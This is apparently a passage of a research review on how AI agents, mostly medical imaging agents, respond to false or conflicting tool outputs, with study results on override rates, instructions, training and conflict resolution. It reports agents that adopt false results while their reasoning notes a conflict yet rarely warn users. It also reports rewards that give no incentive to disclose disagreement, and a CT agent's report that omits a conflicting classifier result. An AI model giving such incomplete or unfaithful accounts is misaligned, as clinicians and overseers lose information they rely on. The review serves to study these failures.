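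Those rates are nearly equal, so GPT-4o didn't especially favor its memory or the tool. It was poor at distinguishing the right answer from the wrong one, and chose correctly about 58% of the time when one of the two was right. The tool was right in 7.2% of all questions where they conflicted and memory in 2.7%, so always trusting the tool would have been correct in 73% of the conflicts where one was right. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar rates.

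These numbers warrant some caution because Cheng and colleagues report an average conflict rate of 49.8% over seven models, but the rates they list for those models average 39.9%. They also describe their measures of bias in more than one way, and the models are now old. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) complicates the explanation too. In its experiments with Python and Wikipedia, outside evidence reliably helped when the model's initial belief was weak, but it could overturn correct answers even when the belief was strong.

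A second explanation is competing text, as in the blood-count study. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* argues that a model with fixed parameters can't ignore anything in its input. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have dropped the classifier's diagnosis because it couldn't ignore the three retrieved patterns. If so, telling it to trust the classifier more might help less than withholding patterns for the wrong diseases.

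The format of an output can also keep an agent from using it, even when the agent doesn't reject the content. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) show this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using a chemistry simulator that always returns the same result for the same input. They asked agents 158 multiple-choice questions whose answers the simulator could compute. In one condition, the simulator's report appeared directly in the text the model reads. In another, the software saved the report as a file and gave the agent a table of contents, as many current systems do with long outputs.

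When the report was in a file, three GPT-5 models didn't open it in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually read a second file instead, which they had asked the simulator to write and which held the same value with more digits. In one run, the pH was 2.751 in the report and 2.75065 in the second file. GPT-5.1 cut off the extra digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750, a wrong option.

To rule out differences in the calculation, Zhang and colleagues froze GPT-5.2's runs just after the simulation and continued each one twice, once with the report in the text and once with it in a file. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the text and 61.8% with it in a file. In runs where GPT-5.2 had seen the correct value, an instruction naming the report as the source to trust raised the share of right answers from 82.4% to 98.8%. An instruction to round correctly had no effect. The problem depends on the model,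 since Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the report unopened in only about a tenth of runs and lost no accuracy. A medical agent could fail in the same way if its software saved a long radiology report to a file and the agent answered from its own summary.

Finally, an output can be right but irrelevant to the question, and an agent that keeps its diagnosis after such an output isn't neglecting it. The lung outlines in Huang and colleagues' chest X-ray set are accurate, but the lungs are there whether the patient has COVID-19, another infection or neither. To avoid such outputs, TUNE instructs the model to outline something else if the mask would look the same whichever answer is correct.

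*When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a trained classifier for networks of linked documents and found that they adopted its output wholesale, and that stronger models did so more completely. The findings above therefore don't show that agents usually neglect their tools.

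## How often do agents adopt tool outputs that were wrong?

In a small study of medical imaging agents, a false tool result overturned 8% to 83% of the agents' correct answers, depending on the model. The same false claim overturned 77% to 89% when it was attributed to a radiologist. Studies outside medicine report similarly wide ranges, and part of the variation comes from how plausible the error is.

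People also adopt wrong outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. An omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it, and a commission error is giving up a correct judgement to follow the system's wrong advice. An agent's override rate measures commission errors. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

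### A false finding about a medical image

Roy and colleagues tested four Claude models in August 2026 on 20 yes/no questions, drawn at random from a public set of questions about radiology images. The agent first answered from the image alone, then answered again after the researchers introduced a claim that was the opposite of the truth. In one condition, an image-analysis tool that the agent could call returned the claim as structured data. In another, the researchers placed the claim in the conversation as a quotation from a radiologist.

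| Model | Cases first answered correctly | Override rate, tool | Override rate, "radiologist" | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% | 5.6 (−5.3 to 5.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% | 42.9 (3.5 to 42.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% | 66.7 (25.5 to 66.7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% | 69.2 (22.7 to 69.2) |

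No agent deferred to the tool on a question where it resisted the radiologist, so each interval ends at the observed difference. The method accounts for chance in which source an agent deferred to when it deferred to only one, but not in how often that happened, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. After a correction for testing four models, the difference is statistically significant only for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

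The design can't show that agents defer to doctors more than to machines, because the two claims also reached the agent in different ways. The radiologist's claim was prose in the user's message, so the agent received it without requesting it. The tool's claim was data, marked as tool output, and arrived only after the agent requested it. Any of these differences could explain the gap. For example, the agent may have agreed with the quotation because it treated it as the user's own opinion. Roy and colleagues name two conditions that would separate these explanations, but did not run them: a machine's claim placed in the user's message, and a radiologist's claim retrieved through a tool.

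Part of the gap comes from cases in which the agent never called the tool. Sonnet 5 called it in only 8 of its 15 cases, and counting only those 8 raises its override rate from 20.0% to 37.5%. Excluding cases without a call hardly changes the other models' rates, and the gap remains large for the three newer models.

Opus 5 seems to have resisted the false findings mainly by making little use of the tool. It gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool returned the correct finding or the false one, while Haiku 4.5 did so in 4 of 20. Better image reading does not explain why the newer models resisted the false findings. Without any tool, Opus 5 answered only 72.2% of the questions correctly, while Haiku 4.5 answered 90.0%.

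Roy and colleagues had planned to extend this pilot study to 251 questions. All four models come from one company. The direction of the difference is fairly convincing for the two newest models, but the percentages could easily shift by 20 points in a larger sample.

### Plausible errors and absurd ones

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test outside medicine, with 14 models and three tools. The agents answered factual questions using a web search, summarised documents using a second language model, and did arithmetic by running code. The researchers altered only the part of each tool's normal output that bore on the answer. Their override rate is slightly stricter than Roy and colleagues' because it counts only switches to the false value.

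| Tool | Alteration | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Document summary | Main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Document summary | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | Result off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
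| Code | Result off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Plausible errors were the most harmful with every tool. For a question about Germany's chancellor, the plausible error was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The invented error was "Teslan Fengrave", and the mismatched error, an answer to a different question, was "11". Agents adopted invented answers about three times as often as mismatched ones, perhaps because a model can't rule out that an unfamiliar person has recently taken office. A wrong classifier score would usually be plausible, since a score of 0.72 doesn't look wrong even if the correct score was 0.30.

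An agent with a high override rate can still be behaving reasonably. A model's memory may be out of date, so following a web search is often sensible. Trusting code is also normally the right policy for arithmetic. When six of the models were given unaltered code results, they answered 99.8% of the problems correctly, which is better than any of the 14 models did alone.

But agents also followed results that they had good reason to reject. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. The override rate for search stayed above 50% even for facts that never change. In half of the arithmetic problems, the researchers also reversed the sign of the result, which a quick check would expose. Agents adopted these less often, but when the result was off by a factor of up to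 2, the four GPT models still adopted a false value in 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve alone.

A model's resistance to wrong outputs from one tool doesn't predict its resistance to wrong outputs from another. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, had an override rate of 4.7% with code and 59.1% with search. More capable models did better with search, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still had override rates of 33% to 40% on 90 of the questions.

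The highest rates came from a test in which the agent could not see the source. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using only a second model's reading report. When the researchers falsified the decisive sentence of the report, the agents adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time. The override rate was 91.9%, but it includes many lucky guesses, because the models answered only 40.3% of these four-option questions correctly without the report. A diagnostic agent that runs on a text-only model is in a similar position, because it cannot see images itself.

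### Who makes the claim, and what it claims

Yang and colleagues also varied how the false content reached six of the models. With search results and summaries, it made little difference whether the content came from a tool, came from the user or appeared under a heading that marked it as context. With arithmetic, however, agents adopted 40.2% of false results that came from running code, but only 1.8% of the same results when the user supplied them.

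The imaging study found the opposite, with the tool less persuasive than text in the user's message. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the claim's source. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the agents also differed in whether they had a tool to call, and a model that can't run code may do the sum itself and notice the error. Still, the two results rule out the possibility that agents always trust tools more than people, or always trust them less.

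Whether a wrong tool output misleads an agent can also depend on what the output claims. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied models that look for security flaws in computer code with the help of notes from an analysis program. They used 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and its repaired version. For flawed functions, the false notes reported that the missing safety check was present (a false assurance). For repaired functions, they reported that the check was missing (a false alarm). Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it.

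In medicine, a false assurance would be a classifier result that indicates no pneumonia in a patient who has it. If the asymmetry seen with code carried over, agents would be least likely to question the errors that leave a disease untreated. Roy and colleagues' data neither confirm nor exclude this. When the false tool result missed a real finding, the override rates were 87.5%, 50.0%, 16.7% and 16.7%, close to the overall rates but based on very few cases. The comparison with code is also imperfect, because a model can reread a function and find the safety check, but a second look at a faint opacity may not resolve whether the tool was wrong.

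### Doubts that never reach the user

An agent that adopts a suspicious result could at least warn the user, but in Yang and colleagues' search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of answers containing a false value included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53% of its search answers that contained a false value. Excluding that model, the overall rate was 1.5%.

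The agents' reasoning often mentioned a problem. Yang and colleagues studied two Qwen models whose full reasoning text is available, searching for signs of doubt in the arithmetic runs where the models went on to present a false value. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, and it contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Yet the smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 answers, and the larger one in 12 of 173.

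The label "conflict" covers any complaint about the output, including its formatting or rounding, so the 96% overstates how often the model flagged the value itself as suspect. The GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4% to 14% of arithmetic runs, but those figures may be too low because their developer releases only summaries of the reasoning, which can omit doubts.

Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on three models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), recorded just after a tool returned a result. The classifiers distinguished correct from altered results almost perfectly. They may have detected little more than a reversed sign, but the models failed at least partly because they didn't use information in their activations.

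The imaging agents also rarely acknowledged a disagreement with the false claim when they abandoned a correct answer. Roy and colleagues used an LLM judge to look for such acknowledgements in the agents' reasons. Agents had abandoned correct answers in 11 combinations of model and condition. The judge found no acknowledgements in 10 of these, and 2 in 13 cases in the other. In one case, Opus 5 first described both sides of the diaphragm as normally domed. After reading the claim, which was attributed to a radiologist, it wrote that the dome shape was lost.

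An agent can express doubt without acting on it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), one model used more cautious language early in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded.

### When a bad tool is worse than no tool

Tests of a tool usually compare an agent that has the working tool with one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues compared three conditions, keeping the agent's loop and instructions the same while its tool returned genuine evidence, misleading evidence or nothing useful. The last condition measures how well the agent does using only its own knowledge.

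From the three scores one can calculate how often a tool may mislead before the agent would be better off without it:

break-even share = (score with genuine evidence − score with none) / (score with genuine evidence − score with misleading evidence)

The formula assumes that the tool either works or misleads for a whole question. Scores for multi-step questions measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

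| Model and task | Genuine | None | Misleading | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, multi-step questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

Misleading evidence was worse than none in every row. GPT-4o has a much lower break-even share than Qwen2.5-7B on the same task because it answers more questions correctly without searching, so it gains less from a good search and loses more from a bad one. By the same reasoning, a diagnostic agent that reads X-rays well without tools would gain less from a correct tool output and lose more from a wrong one.

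The results of the search test, however, overstate the danger of false evidence, because the misleading text was mostly irrelevant paragraphs, not a false answer to the question. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, which suggests it often kept searching until it ran out. The calculator test better resembles a faulty classifier, because the tool returned a specific number that was off by about 10%, but the test had only 100 questions. All of the models date from 2024.

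A single error did much less harm when later searches could correct it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when only its first search was misleading and later ones worked normally, compared with 22.3 when it had no evidence. An agent that runs one classifier once and then writes its diagnosis has no later output that could correct an error.

*DeepTumorVQA* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how inaccurate measurements affect medical agents. Its benchmark uses abdominal CT scans and gives agents tools that outline organs and tumours and return measurements such as volume and density. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on 10,000 multiple-choice questions. "Noise" means the researchers added random errors to the measurements, with a typical size of 10% or 50%.

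| Condition | All questions | Measurement | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, no tools | 38.5% | 29.3% | 27.4% |
| Tools with exact measurements | 48.5% | 64.8% | 52.3% |
| Tools with 10% noise | 38.3% | 39.6% | 45.5% |
| Tools with 50% noise | 35.8% | 22.1% | 47.6% |
| Tools, but none that measures | 32.3% | 23.5% | 28.2% |

Adding 10% noise to the tools' measurements cut accuracy on the measurement questions from 65% to 40% and wiped out the tools' overall benefit. Much of the drop occurs because the wrong options lie within 30% of the true value, so a measurement that is 10% off is often closer to a wrong option than to the right one. If the errors are normally distributed, an agent that always picked the option nearest to the noisy measurement would be right only about half to two thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues found only a weak link between the spacing of the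 options and the damage from noise, so spacing may not explain all of the drop. The drop is still what one would expect from an agent that accepts its measurements without checking them.

Noise reduced accuracy less on the medical reasoning questions. Many of them require a grade or a yes/no diagnosis, which a small error often leaves unchanged. But even with 50% noise, accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 28.2% when the agent had no measuring tool. The agent therefore kept about four fifths of the tool's benefit despite errors large enough to make the measurement questions unanswerable. Some of that benefit may have come from the act of measuring, or from having any number to reason from, rather than from the number's value.

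Real tools did less harm than the noise test might suggest. With measurements from TotalSegmentator, a program that outlines organs, Qwen3.5-9B kept 5.4 of the 10.0 points it gained from exact measurements. Another model, which the researchers trained on examples of correct tool use, kept 22.7 of its 25.6 points.

### Why telling agents to be sceptical helps little

The cheapest remedy is an instruction. Yang and colleagues tried three on six models:

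- An instruction to compare tool outputs with prior knowledge lowered adoption of plausible errors from 75.4% to 67.6% for search and from 39.0% to 29.3% for summaries. It also lowered accuracy by three to four points when the tools were right.
- An instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption to 70.0% for search, 35.2% for summaries and, for code, from 40.2% to 30.4%. Accuracy with correct outputs stayed about the same, so this was the best of the three overall.
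- An instruction to report conflicts to the user lowered adoption by only one to three points.

Even with the best instruction, agents adopted most of the false search results. Labeling search results as low-reliability did not help much more, reducing adoption only to 70.3%. Several standard methods of further training either lowered adoption by less than five points or raised it.

Instructions and warnings also produced only small or unreliable improvements in the other studies. In the imaging study, an instruction to check automated findings against the image lowered Haiku 4.5's override rate from 83.3% to 50.0%, but no model's improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A warning that tools may be unreliable raised scores in Zhang and colleagues' study by only 1.4 to 5.7 points. Liu and Gao's most successful instruction gained 18 points on the examples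 they first tried it on, but the gain did not recur on new ones.

The gains were small partly because rejecting bad evidence helps only if the agent has something better to fall back on. Zhang and colleagues had the software run each search twice and discard the results unless the two largely matched. When 70% of results were misleading, this check blocked all the misleading evidence. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.8 points. Llama scored only 2.9 with no evidence, so it had little to fall back on when results were discarded.

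The check also discarded genuine results, which Zhang and colleagues don't emphasise. If 30% of results are genuine and the two searches are independent, both are genuine only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The software accepted 8.3% of results, so it must have discarded most of the genuine ones. The method would not work for a typical image classifier, which returns the same score every time the agent runs it on the same image.

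Liu and Gao had more success by checking each note against an independent source, the code itself. They used a separate call to the model to compare the two, then showed the model which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. An agent could check a classifier's finding against the X-ray in the same way, but the check would be only as good as the model's own reading of the image.

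### Following a tool means following its errors

An agent can achieve an override rate of zero by ignoring its tools. Opus 5 came close to this in the imaging study, and its answers reflected the tool less than any other model's did. An agent that copies its classifier would adopt every falsified result, but its answers would reflect the classifier perfectly. Copying can be the better policy. If the classifier is right for 90% of patients and the agent alone for 80%, copying produces half as many errors as ignoring the tool, though the copying agent would get the worst possible result in a falsification test.

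To follow its tools only when they are right, an agent needs some sign of when they are wrong. In *When the Tool Decides*, the largest agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer as its classifier 97.6% to 99.2% of the time on the main set of documents. Without the tool, its answers matched the classifier's only 17% to 37% of the time, so the agreement was not a coincidence. The agent followed the classifier even on a group of documents where the classifier was right only 30% of the time. It could have requested a score designed to flag likely errors, but in 83% of cases it made a single tool call, read the label and stopped.

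The researchers then replaced the agent's choice with a rule that switched to another tool when that tool looked more reliable. Average accuracy went from 48.1% to 47.5%, although always picking the correct answer when one was available would have reached 65.6%. They estimated that the usual signs of uncertainty, such as the classifier's confidence, could recover at most about a third of that gap. These are small models from 2024 that were instructed to consult the tools, so newer agents may choose better. In the pneumonia case, though, a score of 0.72 should raise any agent's estimate of the disease, and it will raise it just as much when the classifier is wrong unless the image, the report or the patient's symptoms reveal the error.

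## What do agents do when two tools disagree?

In the most direct test so far, untrained agents that received two conflicting answers picked the right one only about half the time. Training on questions with known answers raised this to just under two thirds. Research on the problem is recent, and *Picking the Right Specialist* (February 2026) describes the choice among competing tools for the same subtask as largely unexplored. Most of the experiments compare one image model with another, rather than a classifier with a radiologist's report.

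### Policies for the pneumonia case

When the classifier returns 0.72 and the report marks pneumonia as absent, an agent could follow any of these policies:

| Policy | Answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Always trust one tool | "Pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", depending on the tool | Repeats all of that tool's errors |
| Follow the more detailed text | Probably "no pneumonia", if the agent has the full report | Length is not accuracy |
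| Vote | A tie | Needs a third source or a tie-break |
| Look at the image again | Depends on the model's own reading | The model may read X-rays worse than the tools |
| Learn from outcomes | Whichever source was right in similar cases | Needs cases with known diagnoses |
| Report the conflict | "Possible but unlikely; the sources disagree" | Leaves the decision to the clinician |

When two tools disagree, the better one to follow depends on what each tool returned as well as on its overall accuracy. With the invented error rates for this case, and assuming errors are independent, the classifier and the report conflict for 284 of 1,000 patients. The classifier is positive and the report negative for 192 of them, 144 of whom don't have pneumonia. The reverse is true for the other 92, 64 of whom don't have it. Always trusting the report gives the right answer for 172 of the 284 patients (61%),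 and always trusting the classifier for 112 (39%). The ideal combination rule answers "no pneumonia" in every conflict and is right for 208 (73%).

### A trained agent with two image models

In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained an agent, TEA-CXA, to choose between conflicting tools. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. Its two tools, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, are also vision-language models, and they answer questions about an X-ray. The agent calls them, reads their answers and then gives its own.

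The training method is reinforcement learning. The agent makes several attempts at each question. A correct final answer earns 1 point, and correct formatting of the tool calls and of the answer earns 0.1 each. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of eight attempts follow MedGemma and are right, while the other four follow Lingshu and are wrong. The rewards are 1.2 and 0.2, with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes the agent more likely to follow MedGemma on similar questions. If all eight attempts followed Lingshu, they would earn the same reward and the agent would learn nothing. To make this less likely, the agent's instructions are to trust one tool at random when the two conflict.

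Huai and colleagues tested the agent on 618 multiple-choice questions from CheXbench, using three-fold cross-validation so the agent never trained on the questions it was tested on. The last column covers only the questions where the tools conflicted and one of them was right.

| System | All questions | Right choice in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma alone | 66.7% | 44% (calculated) |
| Lingshu alone | 70.2% | 56% (calculated) |
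| Both tools plus the untrained model's own answer | 67.6% | 46.6% |
| Untrained agent with both tools | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| MedRAX's method with the same model and tools | 69.6% | 57.5% |
| TEA-CXA | 73.8% | 63.8% |

The two calculated figures follow from the published ones. The percentages in the last column fit about 174 conflicts. Lingshu answered 22 more questions correctly than MedGemma overall, and only one tool can be right in a conflict, so Lingshu was right in about 98 conflicts and MedGemma in about 76.

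The untrained agents therefore gained nothing by consulting both tools. They chose about as well as they would have by always taking Lingshu's answer, and their overall scores were slightly below Lingshu's own. Adding the untrained model's own answer made the results worse, because that model scores only 52.4% by itself and mostly added errors.

TEA-CXA chose correctly in about 111 conflicts (63.8%), 13 more than it would have by always trusting Lingshu. The gain is modest and uncertain, since a rough 95% interval for that percentage runs from 57% to 71%. Most of the conflicts (119) came from a set of questions on which the two tools are almost equally accurate. The agent chose correctly in 56.3% of these, which is within the range expected by chance. It did best on a set where Lingshu is clearly the better tool, choosing correctly in 26 of 29 conflicts.

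The comparison also favours TEA-CXA, because it was trained on CheXbench questions with known answers, while the untrained agents had no information about how accurate their tools were. A simple table of which tool does better on each of the three question sets would use the same kind of information and, by the same calculation, would be right in about 99 conflicts. TEA-CXA therefore seems to have learned more than which tool is better on each set.

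Huai and colleagues believe that untrained agents settle conflicts by superficial features, such as how much detail a tool gives. Their evidence is a single illustrated case, in which the untrained agent followed Lingshu's long justification for a wrong answer over MedGemma's short justification for the correct one. The explanation is plausible, but Lingshu is also the more accurate tool, so following it doesn't by itself show that length swayed the agent. The untrained agent also can't have followed Lingshu consistently, because it chose correctly in only 17 of the 29 conflicts, while Lingshu was right in about 23. Swapping the lengths of the two justifications while keeping the answers fixed would test the idea directly.

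The reward also doesn't depend on the reasons the agent writes. If the agent follows MedGemma because MedGemma has usually been right on such questions, but cites an opacity on the image as its reason, it gets the same 1.2 points as it would for giving the real reason. This kind of training teaches the agent which tool to follow but gives it no incentive to disclose that the tools disagreed.

### When an agent can beat its best tool

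Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, define how much an agent could gain by combining its tools:

gap = error of the best single tool − error of the best possible combination

The gap is large when the tools fail on different patients. In Huai and colleagues' experiment, Lingshu was wrong on 29.8% of the questions. An agent that always chose the right tool would have been wrong on about 17.5%, a gap of 12.3 points. TEA-CXA closed 3.6 points of that gap.

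Gan and colleagues gave the same 7-billion-parameter model six tools that score an X-ray for a named disease, three of them classifiers from TorchXRayVision. The agent answers with a probability p that the disease is present. Most of its reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the image's label marks the disease as present and 0 if not. It gains another 0.1 for being right when most of the tools it called are wrong, and loses 0.1 for being wrong when most of them are right. The researchers also trained it more often on images on which the tools disagreed.

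They trained the agent on two collections of X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and tested it on six. The table shows accuracy.

| Method | Average of six collections | MIMIC-CXR | RSNA (pneumonia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 64.0% | 80.8% | 49.2% |
| CheXzero, the best single tool on average | 74.7% | 74.6% | 68.3% |
| Best tool for each disease | 73.4% | 80.4% | 49.2% |
| Majority vote, with ties counted as negative | 77.6% | 77.4% | 74.5% |
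| Trained agent | 82.2% | 81.0% | 77.2% |

The agent beat its best tool by 7.5 points on average but by almost nothing on MIMIC-CXR, where CheXagent was already about as good as the agent. The RSNA results show why it is risky to trust whichever tool did best before. The "best tool for each disease" rule has exactly the same score as CheXagent there, which suggests that the rule chose CheXagent for pneumonia because of its results on other collections. On RSNA, CheXagent's score was close to chance.

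Voting did surprisingly well, but only with the right tie-break rule. Its average fell from 77.6% to 70.9% when ties counted as positive. When the only votes come from a classifier and a report, as in the pneumonia case, every conflict is a tie, so the tie-break rule decides the answer.

On three of the collections, the agent's average accuracy also rose with the number of tools it could call, from 70.3% with one to 71.2% with two, 77.6% with three and 77.8% with all six. The third tool helped on two collections but lowered accuracy on MIMIC-CXR from 81.7% to 77.9%. Gan and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for cases where the tools disagreed, so their results don't show how often the agent sided with the correct tool.

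An agent can also learn from past cases without changing its model. Li and colleagues' system stores its scores for earlier tool calls and looks them up when a similar question arises. On ChestAgentBench, this raised accuracy from 64.0% to 65.2% with Qwen3-VL 32B and from 83.1% to 85.7% with GPT-5.5. Replacing the Qwen agent's own scores with ones based on the correct answers gave about the same accuracy (65.1%). But the agent cross-checked less with the memory. After calling a general question-answering tool, it called the classifier next 16% of the time, compared with 29% without the memory. Some conflicts may therefore disappear because the agent never runs the tool that would have disagreed.

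### Looking again, or looking at similar patients

*CXRAgent* settles conflicts by checking the tools' statements against the X-ray. For each statement, the language model that runs the agent lists features of the image that support or contradict it, then rates its confidence as high, medium or low. It doesn't use a low-rated statement directly, and it can call another tool instead.

The developers tested this check on questions with four possible diagnoses. They presented all four as if they were tool outputs, so three were wrong and one was right. The "no tools" column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper.

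| Image source and model | No tools | Four outputs, no check | Four outputs, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, GPT-4o | 29.7% | 25.6% | 27.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR, Qwen-VL-Max | 31.7% | 26.1% | 31.8% |
| CheXpert, GPT-4o | 49.7% | 42.0% | 46.2% |
| CheXpert, Qwen-VL-Max | 51.4% | 43.7% | 45.6% |

The check raised accuracy by 1.9 to 5.7 points, which the developers count as a success. But in three of the four rows, the model still did worse than with no tools. The four outputs carried no information, because each possible answer appeared once, so an ideal reader would have ignored them. The check undid some of the harm from distracting text.

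With real tools, the check raised average accuracy on 11 CheXbench tasks from 60.5% to 64.3% with GPT-4o and from 63.0% to 65.4% with Qwen-VL-Max. These averages include questions where the tools agreed. The check relies on the same model that writes the final answer, so it shares that model's weaknesses in reading X-rays.

*RadAgents* (Zhang, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) retrieves three X-rays similar to the patient's, with accompanying text such as patient notes, and GPT-4o uses them to decide between conflicting tools. A separate language model filters out faulty outputs, such as a badly drawn outline, but can't correct them. Retrieval raised the average score for describing findings from 0.426 to 0.463 and for writing reports from 0.382 to 0.418.

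Those scores measure how closely the text matches a reference across all cases. Retrieval could raise them by supplying typical wording, even where no tools conflicted, so they are weak evidence about how the agent resolves conflicts. The method also carries a risk seen in the blood-count study, where retrieved text about other diseases appeared to displace a classifier's correct diagnosis.

### Reporting a conflict without settling it

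An agent can report a disagreement without resolving it. If doubt remains after its checks, *CXRAgent* is supposed to write a "cautious interpretation" that mentions the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't report how often it does.

*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to weight the findings of specialist models for electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound. The system measures how far the findings differ in meaning, then gives each one a weight proportional to c(1 − d), where c is the specialist's confidence in its own wording and d is its disagreement with the others. The language model receives these weights in its prompt. With only two specialists, however, d is the same for both and cancels out, so confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give weights of 57% and 43% whether or not the findings agree. The more useful part of the design for a conflict between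 two tools is a separate uncertainty score, which disagreement still affects. The system refers a case to a clinician when that score exceeds a threshold.

The training reward can also affect whether an agent expresses doubt. In the pneumonia case, where the right probability is 25%, Gan and colleagues' main reward averages 0.81 for an answer of 0.25, 0.75 for a flat "no" and 0.25 for a flat "yes", so an honest probability scores highest. TEA-CXA's reward gives "no pneumonia" full marks in 75% of such cases and adds nothing for admitting uncertainty. But a probability of 0.25 doesn't tell the clinician that two sources disagreed, since two weakly negative results could produce the same number.

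### A classifier against a written report

None of these studies gives an agent both a classifier's scores and a radiologist's report on the same X-ray and records which one it follows. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) come closest in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to compare a real report with TorchXRayVision's scores for nine findings and flag any disagreement. A score above 0.6 counts as a disagreement if the report rules out or omits the finding.

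The test consists of groups of four pairs, made by combining each of two reports with each of two sets of scores. Each report and each set of scores appears in one consistent pair and one inconsistent pair, so a model that reads only the report or only the scores can't exceed 50% accuracy. The trained model classified 98.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a keyword-matching program. Without training, the same model stayed near 50%.

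The result for the untrained model is worrying because an agent that doesn't notice a conflict can't resolve or report it. The result may not apply to larger models, though. The test also can't show which source to believe, because the scores and the reports came from different patients.

Other experiments set false text against the image, without tools. In *MC-CXR* (2026), rewritten preliminary notes overturned 78.1% of the answers that models had got right from the image alone, and rewritten reports from earlier examinations overturned 60.9%. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found similar behaviour in stronger models, with misleading text overturning 66.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers and 61.9% of GPT-5's. This suggests that an agent that looks at the X-ray again may still follow the report. It doesn't show that the agent would follow the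 report over a classifier, because the classifier's 0.72 also reaches the model as text. A direct test would need X-rays with their original reports, classifier scores for the same images, and a diagnosis from another source, such as a CT scan, to establish which was right.

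## Does the written justification name what moved the diagnosis?

When a user's hint changed the findings of an agent that reads chest CT scans, the agent's report or trace mentioned the hint in only 37% of cases. On similar tests, general reasoning models have mentioned the hint in 25% to nearly 90% of such cases. Training may contribute to the problem, because some developers train diagnostic models on justifications written after the diagnosis was known.

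### How RadAgent builds a report

The CT agent is RadAgent, which Roschewitz and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. It runs on Qwen3-14B, a language model that reads only text, so it gets all its information about the scan from its ten tools. These include a classifier for 18 diseases, programs that outline organs or select image slices, and two vision-language models that answer questions about the scan. One of the two, CT-Chat, can also write a whole report in a single step.

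RadAgent starts from a CT-Chat draft and works through a checklist of nine items, such as the airways, the lungs and the heart. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the checklist and a radiologist corrected it. At each step, the agent records its findings so far, calls a tool and revises them. The final report summarises the last version of this record. Roschewitz and colleagues call the record transparent because it links each finding to the tool results that support it.

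The agent's instructions partly undo this. They require it to resolve contradictions between tools and keep only the consensus in its record, and they allow the report to omit which tool produced which finding. In one published trace, the draft mentions nodules a few millimetres wide, and the classifier then returns "negative" for lung nodules with a probability of 0.43. The final report includes the nodules and leaves out the classifier's result. The agent may well have been right, since a classifier can easily miss nodules that small, but a clinician who read only the report would not learn that the classifier's result conflicted with this finding.

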